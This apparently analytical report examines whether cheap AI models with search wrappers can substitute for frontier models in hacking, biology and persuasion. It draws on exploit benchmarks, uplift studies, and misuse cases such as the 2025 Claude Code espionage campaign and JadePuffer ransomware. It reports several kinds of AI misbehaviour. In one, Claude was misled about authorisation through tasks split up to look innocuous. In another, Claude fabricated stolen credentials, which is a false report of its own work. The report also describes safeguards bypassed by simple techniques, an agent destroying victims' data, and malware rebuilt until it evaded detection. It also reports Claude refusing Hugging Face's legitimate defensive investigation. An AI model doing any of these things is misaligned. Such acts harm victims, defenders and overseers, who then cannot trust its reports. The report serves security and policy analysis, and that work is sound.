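An attacker who finds a flaw usually also needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain control. AISLE asked its cheap models how they would approach building one, but did not ask them to build it and never ran their suggestions. None of the models arrived at Mythos Preview's solution to one practical difficulty, although several proposed alternatives that Fort thought plausible.

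The two sides disagree less about exploit building than readers might expect from the headlines. Fort says AISLE does not claim to match Mythos Preview at this, and Semgrep considers it the model's biggest advance.

Anthropic tested two models on exploiting flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview built one 181 times and got as far as limited control another 29 times. If both models made the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often. Fort puts the price of Claude Opus 4.6 at about a fifth of Mythos Preview's, so if the attempts were also about the same length, a working exploit from Claude Opus 4.6 would cost roughly 18 times as much.

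Two successes are still useful to an attacker with a large budget, provided that failed attempts are harmless. But a weaker model may never succeed on harder flaws. In Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control far more often than any other model, which is consistent with this.

UK AISI and the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, later used the same benchmark to test Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 gained full control on none of the benchmark's 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. Kimi K3 often completed earlier stages of the work, and it scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model. Partial progress may be of very little use to an attacker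 who needs a finished exploit.

The ability to build exploits also lowers the cost of finding flaws. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so a model that can write one can filter its own findings automatically, while a cheap model that can't needs further review by models or people. Semgrep notes that this filter would discard real flaws that the model failed to exploit. But it could save much expert review, so a more expensive model may be cheaper overall even when both models can spot the same flaw.

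### How far open-weight models lag

An attacker can also wait for a better open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

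The new estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the cyber range The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also did little to tune its setup for the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

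CAISI reached a similar conclusion in the same month, judging that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

At list prices, the open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. On these tasks, the cheaper model can replace the more expensive one without search.

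On the longer attacks, by contrast, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not the best even when it came out. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But the extra runs add nothing if all 70 stop at the same obstacle. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan.

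Epoch AI later estimated a slightly longer gap. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability as the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported this result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and open-weight models, so the two estimates don't show that the gap widened over the summer.

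GLM-5.3 has also narrowed the gap in building exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it could build complete exploits without human help, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In the researchers' simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI.

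An Epoch AI experiment supports their main finding. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows where the flaw is, so working from one is easier than finding an unknown flaw. But the model still had to write the exploit, which Claude Opus 4.6 had almost never managed in Anthropic's tests on a different set of Firefox flaws.

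The best closed models have moved further ahead on the hardest tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a cyber range with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. With their hacking safeguards switched off, both of OpenAI's new models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model only a few months earlier, never solved it. Extra attempts by the older model are unlikely to close a gap that large.

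### Which tasks allow substitution

A cheap model can replace an expensive one when it already succeeds sometimes, a computer can check the result with little computation, and failed attempts have no consequences. Most capture-the-flag tasks meet these conditions, and DeepSeek v4 Flash's results on Cybench show how much a larger budget can improve a good cheap model's performance. Turning a published fix into an exploit is similar, because the attacker can test each attempt on a private copy of the software.

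Cheap models are also well suited to searching source code for common kinds of flaw, because the work divides into thousands of small, independent pieces. The limit is the effort needed to sort real flaws from false alarms. This favours attackers, because an attacker may need only one real flaw and can ignore the rest of the list, while a defender who wants to remove every serious flaw needs the cheap model to recognise all of them.

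A cheap model with search is less suitable for finding subtle flaws, because small models may confidently judge the code to be safe. It is also less suitable for investigations like the log-searching test, where an early mistake can make all the later work useless. Substitution fails almost completely when the task needs a step the cheap model has never managed, as with Kimi K3 on full exploits or GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy. In those cases, an attacker would do better to wait for a stronger model than to pay for more attempts.

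Long attacks on networks fall in between. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best models that UK AISI and CAISI cite finished it in 6 or 7. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, nine attempts would give it a 61% chance of finishing at least once, about the same as a single attempt by one of those models. This estimate is very rough, because one success in ten is compatible with rates from under 1% to about 45%. More importantly, a real company's network does not reset after a failed attack, so the better model's higher chance on the first attempt matters much more there than the cheaper model's lower price.

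Search can also improve the expensive model, and newer models tend to gain more from extra compute. None of these studies compared a cheap model using search with an expensive model on the same total budget, including the cost of checking. But many attackers can't use the expensive model at any price, because its developer restricts access or the model refuses to help. They would care more about whether the model they can get ever succeeds than about which model costs less per success.

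## Biology, chemistry and persuasion, where success is harder to check

Most of the hacking tests came with a quick, reliable check. A new chemical or an altered protein needs a laboratory test, which can take days or weeks, and testing a persuasive message means finding out whether it changes anyone's mind. A model can still write ten thousand candidates overnight, but nobody can test them all, so most of the extra attempts are wasted unless there is an easier way to choose among them.

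### Predicting the result of a slow test

Suppose a company wants a washing-powder enzyme that works in cold water. A model proposes 1,000 variants, of which 10 would work, and the laboratory has time to test five. If it picks five at random, it has about a 5% chance of including at least one that works.

If a predictive model approves 80% of the working variants and mistakenly approves 5% of the others, its list will have about 58 variants, 8 of which work. Testing five from that list would find a working one a little over half the time, which is a large improvement even though the predictor is imperfect. But proposing 10,000 variants instead of 1,000 would barely improve those odds, because about 14% of the variants on the list would still work.

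A predictor that ranks candidates makes better use of a long list. If predicted and real quality both roughly follow a bell curve, the average gain from keeping the candidate with the highest predicted score out of k is

gain = r × σ × m(k)

Here σ is the standard deviation of real quality among the candidates, r is the correlation between predicted and real quality, and m(k) is the average maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. m(k) is about 1.6 for 12 candidates, 1.9 for 20 and 3.2 for 1,000.

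So going from 12 candidates to 1,000 only doubles the gain, and raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 does the same. If r is zero, the search gives no gain, and if r is negative, the wrapper does worse than keeping the first candidate. The formula probably overestimates the gain for very long lists, since candidates with extreme scores tend to be unlike the predictor's training data.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, illustrates how much the gain from extra runs can depend on being able to check the answers. Picking the best of three runs by comparing them with the reference answer raised the average score by 4.5 points. Two ways of combining the runs without the reference answer changed the score by −0.2 and +0.5 points, while using three times the tokens.

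The choice of predictor can also change which search method looks best. *Inference-Time Compute Scaling For Flow Matching* (2025) compared four search methods using a model that generates protein structures, not a language model. All four improved with up to eight times the compute, but their ranking changed when a different score was used to select the structures. Both scores came from a computer, so neither shows which method would do best in a laboratory.

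### Novices answering questions on a computer

The best-known recent evidence on biology concerns human uplift. The two main studies, both from February 2026, seem at first to contradict each other.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The team came mainly from Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Ten participants without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, each worked either with AI or with only the internet, usually on a single coding task. Participants working with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025. The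 longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, so those with AI were right roughly three and a half times as often, though still wrong most of the time. The headline result, that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers.

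The AI group outscored the internet group on seven of the eight sets. It scored lower, 53% against 58%, on a long virology task for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%. About 83% of the participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. In effect, they were running a small search by hand and verifying the results themselves, but they were not good at recognising the right answer.

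The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants found questions from this exam posted online, so the result is weak evidence that people improve on what the models can do alone.

### Novices in a laboratory

Answers to questions about laboratory work are much easier to test than the work itself. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomized trial that CSIS cites. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through practical tasks over eight weeks. The tasks used harmless materials to stand in for the steps of producing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading models with their safety filters switched off. Neither group received technical instruction.

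Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, although the AI group had the higher success rate on four of five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The tasks proved much harder than specialists and experienced forecasters had expected; they had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. In an analysis they added afterwards, pooling all five tasks, they estimate that AI makes success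 on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, whether or not they finished it.

AI probably helped less with the laboratory work in this trial than it helped Zhang and colleagues' participants answer questions. The trial's 95% interval for the core tasks runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio of 4.16 would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 23%, which is 3.4 times as high and above that interval. The two results are compatible because knowing what to do was only part of the difficulty in the laboratory. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

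### What the two studies can say about search

No participants in either study had a search wrapper, so the results can't separate the effect of search from that of the model. They do help show where search might matter.

Participants in the laboratory could attempt each task as often as time allowed, and a real experiment showed whether each attempt had worked. On the cell-growing task, the AI group needed fewer attempts and succeeded about six days earlier. When each attempt is slow, advice that improves the next one helps more than being able to generate many alternatives.

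On another task, the models often got technical details wrong, and the AI group asked for the right materials no more often than the internet group did. A wrapper with a good automatic check might have caught some of those errors. It could not have done the manual work, and people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. (The trial did not assign how much people used AI, so this is only a correlation.)

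Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the effect of extra scaffolding and tools. The models in the trial are also well over a year old. The trial is good evidence about unaided novices with mid-2025 chatbots, but it provides little evidence about a skilled person using a current model with a wrapper.

### Tests that come closest to varying search

No published study appears to have varied the number of attempts, the token budget or the selection rule on a biology safety benchmark while keeping everything else the same. In chemistry, there seems to be no study even roughly like this. The closest benchmark McFadyen and colleagues used was HealthBench, which tests medical advice, and larger budgets barely helped on it.

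Such a study would be feasible because computers can mark some biology tasks. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had agents write code for a laboratory robot and checked the code automatically. Two models got full marks in all ten runs, while human experts averaged 20%, partly because of programming mistakes. Liu and colleagues report the average of ten runs, which estimates how well a model does in a single attempt. They did not test how much a wrapper could improve the score by choosing among the ten.

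The reported figures suggest that search could help a lot on the robot task. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 51%, with a standard error of 14 points. For ten runs, that implies a standard deviation of about 44 points, close to the maximum possible, so most runs were probably either nearly perfect or nearly worthless. A verifier that could tell the good runs from the bad ones would have raised the score well above 51%.

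A small follow-up with a real robot supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model, produced working code in all three trials, a better record than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think it did better because a person kept returning error messages until the code ran, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its own work. This repeated correction is serial revision, and it worked because a computer could detect the errors immediately.

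Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRYLAB-Bench*, come closest to testing search on a hazardous design task. They asked 15 models to propose changes to proteins in 30 scenarios with potential for misuse, then scored the proposals against about 188,000 existing laboratory measurements that the models could not see. Evaluators can therefore check proposals quickly and fairly reliably without anyone making anything dangerous. The models had only predictive software to guide them, as an attacker without a laboratory would.

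The first proposals scored an average of 0.36 standard deviations above the typical measured variant. The average rose to 0.41 after one round of revision with the predictive software and to 0.48 after up to four rounds. The share of proposals in the riskiest tenth of variants rose from 21.4% to 23.5%, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. Most of the measured effect was already present in the first proposals, although Wang and colleagues describe the results as a marked amplification of the threat.

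It is also unclear how much of the gain came from search, because the models received more rounds and new information at the same time. Wang and colleagues ran a control with extra rounds and no predictive software, which could have separated the two effects, but found it too noisy to rely on. One of the largest gains they report is based on only three answers, because the model refused 87 of 90 requests.

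Models with lower starting scores tended to gain more, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a ceiling set by the predictive software. This may be partly a statistical artefact, because a model with unlucky first proposals will tend to score higher on the next measurement even if nothing in between helped it. With 15 models, the correlation of −0.42 between starting score and gain would not be statistically significant.

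In one scenario in the experiment, the prediction software was uninformative or misleading. A few models made their proposals worse by relying on it, although most still improved theirs.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Persuasion has the clearest test of search with a learned verifier. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

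A persuader cannot test several replies on the same person and keep the best one, because the first reply changes the conversation. The researchers therefore trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

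This method is repeated sampling with selection, applied at every turn. The true test is whether a person's opinion changes, and a scoring model trained on thousands of real cases is used as a substitute for that test. Only the scoring model needed training, and selecting replies leaves the persuading model unchanged, so the result belongs with search wrappers. Hackenburg and colleagues instead class the method as "post-training", and the UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, presents the result as evidence that post-training matters more than model size.

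Selection added 2.3 points to the open-weight models' average effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. It added only 0.6 points to the leading commercial models' average of 9.8, according to the version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper accepted by *Science*. Training the open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion.

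The comparison isolates the value of the scorer unusually well. Picking one of twelve replies at random would be no better than writing a single reply, so the gain must come from using the scorer to choose. But the comparison does not hold spending equal, and the same money might have bought a larger model.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their replies were more alike, which left the scorer less to choose from (a smaller σ in the formula above). The number of candidates matters much less. Going from 12 to 20 candidates should raise the gain by about 15%, which can't explain why selection didn't help commercial models in the second experiment (−0.1 points) but helped them slightly in the third (+0.8). The third experiment also used a partly different set of models.

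The result most relevant to misuse involves Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop. Selection raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with or slightly above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

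That conclusion needs some qualification, because the small model matched GPT-4o only with a version of GPT-4o choosing its replies. In an average conversation of seven turns, the system would write 84 candidate replies and have the larger model score each one. Someone who wanted to avoid commercial providers altogether would need an open-weight scorer, which the experiments did not test, and tens of thousands of conversations with measured outcomes to train it. Once someone had built such a scorer, others could use it with far fewer resources. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a larger effect, 11.8 points, without any selection, although that figure comes from a different experiment.

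In the open-weight models, selection also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points and added about one factual claim per conversation. The scorer had learned to predict changes of opinion, and its training did not reward accuracy. The false claims may not explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a larger Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive.

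In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues did not report a similar follow-up for replies chosen by the scorer. The participants were also paid, and they talked about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes on average. A scorer trained on such conversations may poorly predict what persuades unpaid users, who can leave at any time.

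## From test scores to real attacks and real defence

Breaking into a system is only one part of an attack. The attacker also has to choose a target, avoid detection long enough to do something useful, and then profit, for example by collecting a ransom or selling stolen data. A search wrapper that raises a model's score on hacking tests may help with some of these steps but not others.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker gets into 20% of the organisations they try, stays undetected for long enough in half of those, and makes money from 30% of the cases that remain. The whole attack succeeds 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 3% of the time. If search raises the first figure to 80%, the attack succeeds 12% of the time, a fourfold increase. Further gains on that step add little, because even an attacker who always got in would succeed only 15% of the time.

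### Which steps an attacker can rehearse

Target selection is easy to repeat because a model can read public information about thousands of organisations, and a poor choice wastes only some computing time.

Gaining access is partly a resettable task. An attacker with a copy of the target's software can test an exploit on it as often as they like, but using the exploit on the real network may alert someone. Many attackers don't need an exploit. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a 2025 Verizon report in which 20% of data breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22% with misused login details and 16% with phishing. In investigations by the security company Mandiant, 33% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Cheaper exploits would therefore affect only a minority of break-ins, unless attackers switched to them from other methods.

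Attackers can partly practise avoiding detection by running common security products themselves, but they can't reproduce a particular company's staff and monitoring. Profiting is the hardest step to practise, since it depends on whether a victim pays or a buyer wants the data.

An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they hit can get round these limits by treating each new victim as a fresh attempt. If the chance of success is 3% per organisation, 100 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A spy who wants the files of one ministry can't do this. Defenders can make later attempts less likely to succeed by warning one another.

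### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case, a campaign from September 2025. A group that Anthropic identifies as Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

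The group's scaffold divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. It also tracked progress over several days and worked on several targets at once. Because each task looked legitimate on its own, dividing the work also hid its purpose from the model. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones.

People chose the targets and convinced Claude that it was doing authorised security testing. They also approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen login details and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. These figures measure effort, so the human decisions may still have been important.

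The system Anthropic describes resembled many plain loops running in parallel. Its agents tested their work and adapted to the results, but the scaffold did not score alternative attacks and keep the best, so this was not search in the strict sense.

The campaign also had a verification problem. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Trying a password on the real system is a reliable check, but the defender can see it. An attacker therefore can't repeat this check thousands of times, as a wrapper can with software tests.

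### Practice on private copies

Some cases from 2026 come much closer to search. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates set up agents to look for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on lab copies of the products, revising each exploit until it worked.

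This was serial revision with a reliable verifier, while other agents examined different parts of the software in parallel. Anthropic doesn't describe ranking rival exploits, so it was not tree or evolutionary search. One of these workflows still produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month.

The group's members mostly developed the workflows, used the results and took part in the intrusions themselves. They targeted about 50 organisations and stole data from several. They gained access partly through automated exploitation and partly through weak or stolen passwords, so it is unclear how much of the harm depended on the new exploits.

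A Russian espionage group used a similar loop to avoid detection. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions behind the workflows. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", an attacker could now get past new detection rules faster than defenders can write them. A company's own analysts may still notice malware that gets past a known product.

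In a third case, a single French-speaking activist used Claude and a test setup to develop an exploit, then succeeded against at least four websites. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that give software access to a hosted model. The owner of a stolen key pays for the extra attempts, so the cost per success matters much less to the attacker. The provider also sees the activity under a legitimate customer's name.

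These cases can't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic sees only the use of its own models and chose the most notable examples. They also can't show how much search helped the attackers, since nobody observed the same attackers working without it. Only one case of misuse, the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved Anthropic's strongest models.

### Attacks with less human involvement

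*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites two attacks reported in July 2026 as examples of misuse by autonomous agents. It describes one, JadePuffer, as the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model.

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack by an agent, as reported by the researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig who discovered it. The agent entered one server through a known flaw and used it to attack a second. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note. It issued more than 600 distinct pieces of code, and when one login failed, it produced a working fix within 31 seconds.

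The scaffold appears to have been a simple loop in which the agent acted, saw the result and adjusted. The agent once tested two explanations for a failure at the same time, but Clark doesn't describe it choosing among alternative attacks. The retries succeeded because the servers were badly neglected. All the techniques were already known, and nothing locked the agent out after its mistakes.

The agent did much worse at the final step, extortion. It never saved the decryption key or sent it to anyone, so the victim's records were lost and paying would not have recovered them. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a real wallet. Sysdig couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake or the operator had supplied the address. The agent did well at steps where success could be checked immediately, such as logging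 in, but nothing during the attack tested whether the extortion would work.

"Entirely" also overstates what is known about JadePuffer. Sysdig did not see the agent's instructions and doesn't know where the agent got the password for the second server's database. A researcher at the security company Expel argues in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026) that a person still directed the model, and that this person seemed unskilled.

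The other attack was on Thailand's Ministry of Finance. The security company Hunt.io found hundreds of the attackers' files on a server the attackers had left open to the public. The Record reports that much of the operation appeared to run through Hermes, an open-source agent. The files included stolen login details, as well as logs of the agent's work (Paganini, 2026, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*). Hunt.io has not determined how the attackers first got in, so people may have done that part. An agent can run unattended without doing any search, so the reported automation doesn't establish that this one compared alternative attacks.

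Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who ran a DeepSeek model inside the same agent. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so attackers can run them without a provider seeing the attack. But letting an agent run unsupervised is also a risk for the attacker. In this case, the agent accidentally made the attacker's files public, which let the researchers study the operation.

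### The case for defenders

Defenders can use the same search methods, often under better conditions. A software company has its own source code, which an attacker may lack. It can also test private copies without setting off alarms and find flaws before release, when nobody can exploit them yet. Pesoli and colleagues expect the near-term effect to be mainly on defence, because models make it cheaper to find flaws, demonstrate that they matter and draft repairs.

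Organisations that control their own code provide good evidence of this. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla, which fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. One Firefox release fixed 271 flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic has also extensively repaired its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

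Defence involves investigating attacks as well as finding flaws. In *Beyond Success Rate*, extra spending barely helped an agent investigate an attack that had already happened. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face wanted to use Claude Opus to investigate. Happe and colleagues report that Claude refused, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

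### The repair bottleneck

The benefit to defenders depends on someone repairing the flaws that models find. The largest public record of this comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview, and from its related scans of open-source projects. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
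|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages are not a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went directly to maintainers without outside review.

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 findings marked as fixed in it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports from the same count that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed. Maintainers have therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them according to the ledger, compared with about 12% according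 to the dashboard.

The ledger probably understates the pace of repair. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes after early September, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from the 421 recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

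VulnCheck's comparison of the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is also unfair, because most of those findings had not yet reached anyone who could fix them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts some of VulnCheck's criticism but thinks part of it comes from misreading Anthropic's figures. He adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find and quietly repair in their own products.

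Most possible flaws are still waiting for a first human review, which Anthropic calls the rate-limiting step. There is another large backlog after review, when maintainers have to write, test and release a fix. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports are recent, so a low share of fixes is partly due to how little time maintainers have had.

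Sending reports out faster can shift the work of checking them to maintainers. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how Anthropic began in October to send unreviewed reports to open-source projects that had asked for them. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. That figure and the dashboard's 94.2% confirmation rate can both be right, because the dashboard's rate covers findings that outside companies had reviewed and includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers may never fix. Claude also tends to overrate severity. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

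Pesoli and colleagues' cost model helps explain why better search does so little for this bottleneck. They calculate the cost of each accepted repair as

(G + V + R + T) / (N × π)

where G is the cost of generating possible flaws, V of checking them, R of preparing repairs, and T of the maintainers' own review and release work. N is the number of possible flaws and π is the share that are real.

In an invented example, a model finds 1,000 possible flaws for $5 each, and half are real. Checking each one takes an hour at $100 an hour, and repairing each real flaw takes six more hours. The total is $405,000 for 500 repairs, or $810 each. If the model's work were free, each repair would still cost $800. An attacker with the same list would have to check two possible flaws on average to find a real one, for about $210. The attacker still has to turn that flaw into a working attack, but doesn't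 have to repair anything.

Defenders would gain much more from models that made checking and repair less work. Models already reduce the work of checking by building working exploits, and they can also draft patches, but people still have to decide whether a patch is safe to ship. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it before everyone has installed it, as Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox showed. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, which will leave slow projects less time to respond.

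Happe and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents favour attackers in the short term, although defensive AI may restore the balance later. They cite curl's experience before Anthropic's new reporting scheme. The share of curl's security reports that were valid fell from a long-term 15% to 5% in 2025, largely because of worthless AI-generated reports, and the project stopped paying for reports in early 2026. Better AI then improved the reports so much that maintainers were spending several hours a day on good ones. Curl's experience supports the claim that maintainers are overloaded, but it doesn't show whether attackers are gaining more than defenders.

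### More recorded flaws

Happe and colleagues report that March and April 2026 had the most newly recorded flaws of any months since the main public list began in 1999. Linux kernel maintainers attribute the rise in their project's numbers to better bug reports and acknowledge that language models played a part.

If attackers exploit a constant share of recorded flaws, the number of exploited flaws grows with the total. To use invented figures, if the yearly total doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 and attackers exploited 1% in both years, the number of exploited flaws would rise from 500 to 1,000. If AI mostly found obscure flaws that attackers ignore, the share would fall rather than stay constant.

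Even in this example, the danger would not necessarily have doubled. Recording a flaw doesn't create it, and users are safer once they have installed a fix. The number of exploited flaws also doesn't show how many attacks occurred, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Better detection could also raise that count. But attackers need time to exploit a newly recorded flaw, so an early count for any year may be too low.

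Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws Anthropic is credited with finding. VulnCheck counted 442 of them, about 0.5% of all flaws recorded in 2026 by early November, and knew of two that attackers had exploited. Defenders may have reached these flaws first, but some may have become public too recently for attackers to have used them.

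## How model developers allow for search in dangerous-capability tests

Before a leading AI company releases a model, it tests whether the model could help someone cause severe harm. The result helps determine which safeguards the model needs. Attackers have not built anything around the model yet, so the testers have to estimate what it could do with good search wrappers, including ones nobody has written.

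### Five steps, all affected by search

The large developers use different vocabularies for a broadly similar procedure:

1. Name a threat.
2. Choose proxy tasks, which are safe to run but need the same abilities.
3. Elicit the model's best performance on those tasks.
4. Compare the result with a threshold set in advance.
5. Leave a margin for improvements that other people may make later.

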